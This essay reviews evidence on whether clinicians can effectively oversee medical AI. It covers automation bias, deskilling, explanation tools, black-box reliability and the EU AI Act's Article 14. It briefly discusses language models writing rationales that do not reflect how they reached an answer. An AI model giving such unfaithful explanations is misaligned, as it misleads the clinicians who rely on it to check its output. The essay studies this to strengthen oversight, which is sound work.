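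The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. The researchers suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea of the diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Dismissing correct suggestions could have the same cause as the seemingly opposite problem in Pakistan, where physicians trusted the model too much. Doctors who can't tell a model's good advice from its bad advice will sometimes ignore the good advice and follow the bad.

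*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, contrasts such results with what it calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. It also cautions that many participants in these studies had never used an advanced language model, and that a written case is a small part of a doctor's work. The model is given facts that a doctor would normally have to find by questioning and examining a patient. Goh's trial also used only six cases and a model that is now several generations old.

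Other ways of combining doctors and models have worked somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial that found a modest improvement with GPT-4 when doctors received patient information in stages. It also cites work suggesting larger gains when doctors are trained in AI or when the software is part of a collaborative process.

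Sánchez suggests that AI has helped most in narrow tasks because the output points to a particular spot, which the clinician can easily check by looking. In open-ended diagnosis, the output is a conclusion, and checking it takes about as much reasoning as reaching it. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because no trial has tested it. It fits the Italian trial of the polyp marker, in which doctors found more adenomas with AI and could examine every mark through the camera.

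### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The best evidence that clinicians and AI work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for double reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). The rest were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

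The interval cancer rate is a stricter test than the number of cancers found, because a screening programme can raise that number just by finding harmless ones. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out AI increasing the rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how radiologists read mammograms with an AI product called Transpara. The AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but they read the image before they switched on the AI's marks, which were available only for scores of 8 or more. They had instructions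 to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

At least one radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram, but only those the AI rated most likely to show cancer got a second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7.2% of the women had a score of 10. The total number of readings fell by 44%.

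The radiologists used their own judgment when the AI raised an alarm. In the interim results, from the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 women in its highest risk group. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and sent the other 301 home. If few of those 301 had cancer, then a little over a quarter of the women the AI flagged had cancer, compared with 72% of those the radiologists recalled. Discarding alarms at random would not have raised the proportion.

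Lång and colleagues deliberately used the bias that others try to prevent. They expected a high score to make a radiologist search harder and a low score to make her slower to raise a false alarm. The danger is with low scores, where cancers are so rare that it is hard to stay alert for them. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000 mammograms. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI once they know it is safe.

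AI could help readers in the Swedish trial even though Taib and colleagues found that it made readers miss cancers, because the two studies counted different cancers. Taib and colleagues measured how readers did on cancers that the AI had overlooked, and included an unusually large number of these in the test. The Swedish trial counted all cancers. Readers may lose some cancers that the AI misses and still find more overall, if the AI draws their attention to a larger number that they would have missed.

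The trial compared two whole procedures and had no group with AI alone, so its results don't separate the radiologists' contribution from the AI's. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The radiologist's contribution to detection was therefore positive but small.

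*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports higher detection with AI in the Danish and German programmes too, but women in those programmes were not randomised. The MASAI result comes from one AI product, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) quotes the study's first author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that it does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

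### Losing the skill to check

A radiologist can reject a false alarm because she has read thousands of mammograms. If AI does more of the reading, she may get less practice and lose some of that skill. A 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail, provided the first direct evidence of such a loss. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI polyp detection. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

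That is a large drop in a short time, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they did not randomise anyone, so the patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture, or doctors may have used AI for the examinations where they most expected to find something. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to see polyps or had just become less careful without the green squares, or whether the effect lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

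If the effect is real, doctors who can now check an AI's output may become blind validators. A doctor can check a mark on the bowel wall because she knows what a polyp looks like. As she loses that knowledge, she has to take on trust marks that she could once verify, even though the software and images are the same. Younger doctors may never acquire the knowledge. Ong, Merle and colleagues call this "never-skilling" in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, and suggest that trainees should perhaps work without AI until they have basic competence.

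Cardiologists have no comparable skill to lose by using Anumana's software, because they never learned to recognise most weak hearts from a normal-looking ECG. They could still lose the skills they would use afterwards, such as recognising heart failure from a patient's symptoms.

Ong and colleagues, who include flight safety staff at Lufthansa, compare medicine with aviation, where the problem arose decades earlier. Automation made flying safer, but it also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and so more dependent on automation. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed as they approached San Francisco. They had set it up wrongly and didn't notice that the aircraft was becoming too slow to stay in the air. It crashed, killing some of the passengers.

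Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights in good conditions. Crews stay engaged by regularly recording altitude and fuel and comparing them with the flight plan. European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Ong and colleagues recommend similar measures for medicine, including regular work without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and occasional unannounced breaks from it.

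These measures suit an endoscopist much better than the general practitioner. A pilot who suspects the automatic throttle can check the airspeed display and take over the controls. The Asiana pilots had this check but failed to use it. The general practitioner has no such check without an echocardiogram, so she would learn from simulated failures only that the software is sometimes wrong.

Another aviation practice applies better to medicine. Pilots may not use automatic landing systems outside fixed limits, such as a maximum crosswind. A pilot can follow this rule without judging whether a particular automatic landing is going well. A clinic could likewise forbid the use of an AI tool on groups of patients it has not been tested on.

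### From partly blind to blind

In most of these experiments, the reviewer could see the image or read the case the AI had used. She could not follow how the AI reached its answer, but she could form her own and so at least partly check the output. Automation bias is a failure to make enough use of such evidence, so a doctor who has none isn't biased when she follows an output.

Results from reviewers who can see the image therefore give a generous estimate of how many errors clinicians would catch if they could not check the output. Even skilled readers who could see the image missed many of the AI's errors. When a clinician cannot check the output, her catch rate measures only how often she overrides the AI. Accepting every output does the least harm when the system is accurate, but an experiment on automation bias would give her the worst possible score for doing so.

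It is much less clear how often blind validators would override the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they reported less trust in them. The study contrasts these participants with 223 dermatologists in an earlier experiment, who relied mainly on their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts and others whose trust collapsed after they saw an AI make a mistake. A general practitioner who learns that one of her flagged patients had a healthy heart might start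 to ignore flags, including correct ones.

The closest thing to a real-world test may be the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been receiving those alerts one patient at a time, and their experience had not revealed the problem. This shows that a hospital can't count on individual reviewers to notice that a system performs badly overall. Because the researchers tested only the model, their results don't show how often doctors overrode an alert or whether they were right to.

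Even in medical imaging, the experiments cover only some fields. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, finds controlled tests of wrong AI advice in mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, but none in live ultrasound scanning. In the chest X-ray tests, clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

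In every experiment described here, clinicians had some independent way to check the output. A direct test of what happens without one would not be hard to design for the ECG software. Researchers could take flagged ECGs that look normal to specialists, from patients who have already had an echocardiogram, and ask general practitioners which flags they would reject. If the doctors cannot check the flags, they will reject true and false ones equally often, and if they reject a larger share of the false ones, they have found a cue that nobody has yet described. The researchers could also find out whether the doctors know they are guessing, and whether they override the software less after months without hearing how their patients fared.

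The breast cancer risk score would need a different test, because an individual score, such as 4%, is never obviously wrong. Researchers could artificially raise some scores and see whether doctors treat those women differently from women whose real scores were high.

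## Do explanations help, or is proven reliability enough?

A general practitioner who sees "Low LVEF Detected" next to a normal-looking tracing cannot check the flag. Some propose showing her why the software raised it. Opponents reply that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that it is enough for the software to perform well in testing.

### What an explanation tool shows

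A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output. Feature weights do the same for a table of facts, showing, for instance, how much a patient's age or blood pressure raised a risk score. Other tools display a similar past case, and language models can write a rationale.

Most of these tools are post hoc, meaning they examine a finished model from the outside. LIME, a common one, varies the input, records how the output changes and fits a much simpler model to the results. The doctor sees the simple model's account, which *Black-box AI in Medicine* (Mishra) describes as a "best guess" at what the original model did. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) points out that this adds uncertainty, because the doctor now has to decide whether to believe the explanation as well as the output.

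A written rationale has the same weakness, and its fluency makes the weakness harder to notice. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such rationales are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. A model might diagnose pneumonia because the patient is old, then produce a convincing paragraph about a shadow on the X-ray.

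Even a faithful explanation can leave a doctor unable to tell whether the model is right. For example, a chest X-ray might show a white patch at the base of the right lung. The software reports pneumonia, and its heat map highlights the patch. This tells the doctor that the model used the lung and not, say, a label at the edge of the film. But a tumour, a collapsed piece of lung or fluid from a failing heart can also look like a white patch, and a model that mistook one of these for pneumonia could have produced the same heat map. *Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, 2024) notes that a heat map marks which data the model considered but not why. It does not provide a differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the possible causes and rules them out one by one. To do that, the doctor would ask about fever, order a blood test or find an earlier X-ray, none of which requires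 the heat map.

A glow in the wrong place ought to be more useful, since it suggests that the model has picked up something irrelevant.

### A biased AI, with and without heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice such a glow in a 2023 *JAMA* study. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician saw nine cases, and that 226 were randomly assigned to see heat maps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

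The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps revealed this bias by highlighting low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without a heat map | Change in accuracy with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
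| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of about 73%. The last figure comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of explanation methods. Heat maps therefore reduced the drop caused by the biased models, about 11 points, by about 2 points, and the researchers concluded that the heat maps had not helped clinicians to recover.

Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means. Someone who sees a heat map highlight the ribs must realise that the highlight refers to bone, connect thin bone with age, and work out that the model is treating age as a sign of pneumonia. Radiologists might manage this better than the hospital generalists in the study. But the researchers chose biases that a heat map could show, and many errors can't be shown that way.

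Other imaging studies have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, though the second increase could be due to chance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists did better with explanations about features of the image in front of them than with comparisons to typical cases. It also cites one in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts.

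### Written reasons and cited sources

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging trial in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step rationale. Radiologists who saw the rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

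Spitzer and colleagues think the rationale helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but the figures only weakly support this. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a rationale and between 25% and 31% of those that came without one. Asking for a rationale also raised the number of cases GPT-4 got right from 15 to 16 out of 20. Radiologists still did better with the rationale after a statistical adjustment for this. The advantage disappeared on the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong, but that comparison left out the cases where help mattered most. The 30% figure comes from only four wrong rationales, so the trial can't settle whether rationales help radiologists spot mistakes.

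The list of five diagnoses did worst. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists still gave that answer in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a long list looks complete.

Citations seem to be a better kind of explanation, because a doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. After answering a question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

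The passages did help show whether a particular answer was right. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physician raters found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. Passages were a danger when they seemed to support a wrong answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought they saw some. These numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings, not random assignment, determined which group each case fell into.

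The same data give reason to doubt that citations make review worthwhile. In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at the start, but not both. The physicians ended up right in 141 of these, but would have been right in 171 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. Even where they found no supporting passage, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases.

Two further experiments suggest that explanations make people agree with an AI more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw written explanations accepted 74.6% of right advice, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, though that difference could be due to chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' confidence,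 but their accuracy stayed at about 49%, well below the AI's 76%.

### Explanations that let the user check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of these results: an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. On this theory, whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision.

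Their example is a maze. A user is given an AI's answer that there is a way through, and without an explanation she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall, though the path may have nothing to do with how the AI found the answer. This check can confirm the answer but not refute it, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

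Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons and ask in which of them a person working with an AI did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but only one of the 29 tasks was medical (the treatment of sepsis), and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification.

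They give two reasons why an explanation rarely exposes a model's mistake. The model may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the white patch on the lung. It may also be right for a reason that looks wrong, in which case a doctor who trusts the explanation will reject a correct answer. The second problem grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and its heat map looks odd for 30% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Odd heat maps would then appear on 15 wrong outputs and 95 right ones. If the outputs are yes or no, a doctor who overturned all 110 would correct 15 errors and create 95.

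Explanations that reveal something odd about a model are more useful to the people who build or approve it than to doctors at the bedside. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest, so its predictions could fail in a hospital with different religious customs. Someone needs to discover this once, before the hospital uses the model, because relying on every doctor to notice it would be a poor safeguard.

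A heat map over the ECG would highlight a stretch of tracing that looks normal to the general practitioner. An explanation would help only if it pointed to something she can examine, such as a sign in the neck veins that she had overlooked, but the software has only the ECG. No explanation could verify the five-year breast cancer score, because chance partly determines who falls ill. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether a criminal will reoffend.

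They also say that a clinician who cannot check the AI's output can reasonably defer to it if experience shows that it is right more often than she is. Her decision to defer was sound even if the AI later turns out to have been wrong. But this policy can never make her and the AI together more accurate than the AI alone.

### The case for proven reliability

If deferring can be reasonable, explanations may be unnecessary. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues for putting accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. Careful testing justified using both, and London thinks such testing is often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain its results. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, and he calls a blanket preference for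 simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit offsets that risk.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use reliabilism to argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a black box's result if there are good indicators that the system is reliable. Reliabilism is a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. They add that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. For example, a doctor may be justified in believing a woman's risk score but still not know whether she should take a preventive drug with unpleasant side effects.

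In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether explanations are necessary and no trend over time. They object that many arguments for explanations assume that a doctor who uses a black box relies on nothing else. This objection is fair for a dermatologist, who can compare the software's output with her own view of the mole, but much weaker for a blind validator, who has almost nothing to compare it with.

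### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A drug trial can show that lithium helps more patients than a placebo does without showing in advance which patients it will help. Anumana's validation study has a similar limit. Its figures imply that a general practitioner who knows nothing else about her flagged patient should raise her estimate that he has a weak heart from about 8% to about 30%. That increase is informative about him and a good reason to send him for a scan, but it doesn't establish whether his flag is correct.

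Blackman and Veerapen quote two objections to comparing AI with drugs. One is that the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary care, while an AI's accuracy can drop sharply in another hospital in the same city. Software that had surpassed expert eye doctors during development could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. The other is that a doctor using a black box doesn't know which facts mattered, whereas a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts she is relying on and can decide not to prescribe it if her patient's age or ethnicity was very rare among the people in the trials.

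Both objections are sound, but better testing would largely resolve them. A hospital can measure the software's accuracy on its own patients, and a manufacturer can report results by age and ethnicity. The general practitioner could then use the accuracy figure for patients like hers, as she already can for patients with a history of heart failure.

A third difference, which applies only to some drugs, is that the doctor can see how the patient responds. A doctor who prescribes lithium starts the treatment because the drug is reliable, then asks the patient about his mood, tests his blood and changes the dose. Someone who acts on an AI's estimate of five-year cancer risk may never get such evidence about the particular patient. The same is true of some drugs. If a man takes aspirin to prevent a heart attack and doesn't have one, nobody can tell whether the aspirin was the reason.

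So the comparison is a fairly good argument for using black boxes, but not for having a doctor approve each output. A doctor who prescribes aspirin confirms that the patient has the right condition, has no known allergy to the drug and is willing to take it. Nobody asks her to certify that it will work for him. Similarly, a general practitioner could honestly sign a flag to confirm that the tracing belongs to this patient and that the software suits patients like him. However accurate the software is on average, she could not honestly confirm that this flag is right.

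### Models that doctors can read

Hatherley and colleagues accept that some black boxes belong in medicine, but they reject a general rule that accuracy comes first. They defend interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output and so need no post hoc explanation.

Their main argument is that people are more inclined to reject an algorithm's advice when they find it opaque, and an accurate tool that doctors ignore does patients no good. Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on their own. If they follow a black box that is right 95% of the time, but only in a random 60% of cases, they will be right in 91% overall. If they follow a readable model that is right 93% of the time, and do so in 90% of cases, they will be right in about 92%. The less accurate model leads to slightly more correct decisions, although a hospital could also close the gap by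 persuading doctors to follow the black box more often.

They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. She argues that simple models often do as well as deep neural networks when the data consist of meaningful items such as laboratory results, and that researchers have built some readable image models with little loss of accuracy. Rudin would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if nobody can show a readable model that performs as well. Mishra doubts that readable models will keep up, because their designers rely on what people already understand about a disease, and that understanding grows more slowly than data and computing power.

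This doubt is especially strong for tools that produce blind validators. Anumana's software is useful because it finds weak hearts that cardiologists can't see on an ECG. A model restricted to signs that cardiologists know would be easier to check, but it would probably miss many of those patients. A readable model might still let a doctor catch a senseless rule, like the one about asthma, but the older breast cancer calculators show that it would not let the doctor verify each result.

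### Errors that no clinician would expect

Herrmann and colleagues agree with the critics of black boxes about the problem but doubt that explanations can solve it. They begin with a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with the AI's. She has direct evidence for her diagnosis, such as the look of a lesion or the feel of a lump. Her only evidence for the other diagnosis is the AI's success rate, which suggests that good evidence for it exists but doesn't show what that evidence is. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask for his reasons and argue with them, but the AI gives her no reasons. They conclude that she has no rational way to resolve the conflict.

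That conclusion is too strong if the doctor knows only the two success rates. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, as in their figures, and that the diagnosis is yes-or-no and the mistakes are unrelated. In 2,000 patients, the two would disagree about 370 times, and the AI would be right in 285 of those cases (77%), so the doctor should usually defer to the AI.

Their argument is more convincing when they turn to what a doctor knows about the case. She can often tell when a case is easy for her. Suppose she is right 99% of the time on textbook cases. If the AI's rate stays at 95%, she will be right in about 84% of the disagreements over such cases, and she should trust herself. But to work this out, she needs to know how well the AI does on cases like this one, and she can't assume that what is easy for her is easy for the AI. Image software has labelled a dragonfly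 a manhole cover with 99% confidence. A new camera or a different contrast medium can also make a model less accurate without changing anything a doctor would notice.

People have predicted such errors in some experiments. Herrmann and colleagues reply that those experiments used everyday pictures, such as a bus in a snowstorm, and that the participants already knew what the pictures showed. A doctor, by contrast, consults the AI because she is unsure of the answer.

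Explanations have the same problem. Suppose a heat map highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour. The software may be making an error, like the program that diagnosed melanoma from marks doctors had drawn on patients' skin. It may also have found a real connection that nobody knew about, since a severe disease can affect the whole body. Similar cases from the training data might show that the pattern is common, but not whether it is medically meaningful. Finding out would take research that the doctor has no time to do while a patient is waiting. In some settings, she could not even read an explanation. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of software that recommends where to place stitches during open-heart surgery.

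The general practitioner's problem is simpler than the one they describe, because she has no diagnosis of her own for the software to contradict. The normal-looking tracing is weak evidence against the flag, since the software is meant to find hearts that pump poorly even when the tracing looks normal. She has only the software's success rate to go by, which London would accept. Strange errors are a reason to doubt that rate when her patient or her ECG machine differs from those in the study. She can't tell from one tracing whether the difference matters, but a hospital could find out by comparing several hundred flags with the echocardiograms that followed.

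## What does the AI Act require of the overseer, and can a blind one meet it?

Suppose Anumana sold its ECG software in the EU as a high-risk AI system, and a general practice without an ultrasound machine bought it. Article 14 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that people be able to oversee such a system. Here the overseer would most likely be the general practitioner who sees "Low LVEF Detected" beside a normal-looking tracing. For products such as medical devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, shows no change to Article 14.

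Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The Act does not define that word, but paragraph 2 states that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It mentions in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on testing and data. With the ECG software, the main remaining risk is a wrong result. The general practitioner cannot reduce the number of false flags or missed weak hearts by looking at tracings. Paragraph 2 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and she can prevent some of that, for instance by not starting treatment on the basis of a flag alone.

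Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The second option matters here because Anumana cannot build an echocardiogram into its software, but it could tell practices to arrange one for every flagged patient.

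### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do.

| Ability | General practitioner without an ultrasound machine |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Understanding met, monitoring mostly failed |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Met |
| (c) Correctly interpret the output | Unclear, because "interpret" has two possible meanings |
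| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Met, though she has no basis for choosing which outputs to override |
| (e) Stop the system | Met |

She can learn the software's capacities and limits from the manufacturer's figures. The Act also expects her to monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and "unexpected performance", which is harder. In Anumana's study the software flagged about 22% of the recordings it analysed, so if it flagged everyone one morning she would suspect a fault. She would not notice a slow decline. Suppose she records 100 ECGs a year and eight of those patients have weak hearts. If the software's sensitivity fell from 84.5% to 70%, it would miss about two of them instead of one, and she might not hear about either for years. A hospital with thousands of ECGs and the scans that followed could detect the change.

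The requirement on automation bias concerns awareness, which a warning in the training material may be enough to create. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness is a weak protection even for doctors who can check an output. It helps a blind validator even less, because she may know that she could be relying too much on the software without knowing for which patient.

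AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, suggests a more demanding measure in a non-binding guide to Article 14. The provider adds a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment, and the deployer watches how its staff respond. In the guide's example, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose. The doctor must recognise the mistake and enter the right dose, which he can do because he has the patient's blood values.

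The general practitioner has nothing comparable, and a test that counts only the errors she catches could still give her a good mark. Say the practice shows her 20 flags, 10 of which are false ones planted for the test. If she rejects half of the 20 at random, she will catch five of the false flags on average, and if she rejects all 20, she will catch all 10. An assessor also has to count the true flags she rejects, which would show that she rejects true and false flags equally often.

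The power to override looks like the easiest requirement to meet. The general practitioner must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the software or to disregard its output, and a working reject button lets her do that. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, and that having a person present is not enough. But "able" could mean free to reject a flag or equipped to tell which flags are false. The general practitioner is free to reject any flag but cannot tell which are false, and the wording of this clause requires only that freedom.

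The preamble to the Act suggests that the legislators had more in mind than the override clause. Under Recital 73, it is essential, "as appropriate", that high-risk systems include mechanisms that help overseers make informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene". An overseer who rejects one flag and accepts the next, when both tracings look normal, isn't making an informed decision. Recitals impose no duties of their own, so this one can't turn the override clause into a requirement to detect errors, but it can help courts interpret "effectively" in paragraph 1.

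The last ability is to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. This fits an insulin pump better than software that analyses a ten-second recording and then finishes. For the practice, stopping means no longer using the software, and the safe state is the care its patients received before. The general practitioner can stop using it if the practice gives her the authority, but she lacks the information to judge when she should.

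### Does "correctly interpret" mean knowing whether the output is true?

On a narrow reading, a doctor correctly interprets an output if she knows what it means and how much weight it deserves. A doctor who treated "Low LVEF Detected" as a diagnosis would misinterpret it, since most such flags are false. A doctor would also misinterpret a high Clairity Breast score if she didn't know that the highest scores tend to overestimate the risk. On a wide reading, the doctor must also be able to check whether the output is true of her patient.

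Most of the text favours the narrow reading. Paragraph 4, which covers all high-risk systems, uses the word "interpret". Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The legislators therefore had a word for checking whether an output is true, and they used it for only one class of system.

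Article 13's use of "interpret" fits this reading. It requires the provider to supply instructions for use, including, where applicable, information that enables the deployer to interpret the output. A doctor can learn from instructions what a flag means in general, but not whether a particular flag is right. Article 13 also requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems will have no such ability. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, which would have little point if every lawful system were always right or always checkable.

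The article's purpose supports the wide reading. Oversight is supposed to reduce risks to health, and understanding what a flag means does not protect the patient if the flag is wrong. AESIA goes further and says that people must be able to interpret a system's reasoning mechanisms as well as its results. If that were binding, few deep neural networks could comply. But the clause itself calls for correct interpretation "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", which seems to allow for the tools being limited for some systems.

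The narrow reading is better, and under it the general practitioner meets this requirement too. That helps the provider less than it might seem, because the five abilities exist to implement the first three paragraphs, and a doctor can interpret every flag correctly and still overrule none of the false ones.

### What does "as appropriate and proportionate" excuse?

The provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A manufacturer of software that nobody can check might argue that requiring the impossible would be disproportionate.

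The qualification does allow some exceptions. A button to stop the ECG software mid-analysis would be pointless. If a flag only sends the patient for a scan, and the scan comes soon, there is little reason to require that the doctor be able to judge the flag beforehand.

It is less plausible that the proportionality wording excuses a lack of effective oversight altogether. Proportionality means weighing a measure's burden against the risk it reduces, so a greater risk justifies a heavier burden. The Act uses different words for whether a measure is possible. Paragraph 3 requires built-in measures "when technically feasible", and Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible". Neither phrase ends the provider's duties when a built-in check is infeasible. Paragraph 3 still leaves the measures that a deployer can carry out,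 such as a scan, and paragraph 1 requires, without qualification, that people can effectively oversee the system.

AESIA's guide sensibly recommends that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding its testing and governance should be. For the ECG software, whose flags the doctor cannot check, this would mean that the practice should compensate in other ways, for example by comparing flags with later scans every few months.

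### Must someone review each output?

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. Its first paragraph concerns whether people *can* oversee the system while it is in use, and the override clause lets overseers override an output in any particular situation without obliging them to consider every situation. Only paragraph 5, which applies to remote identification, forbids any action on an output until two people have verified it.

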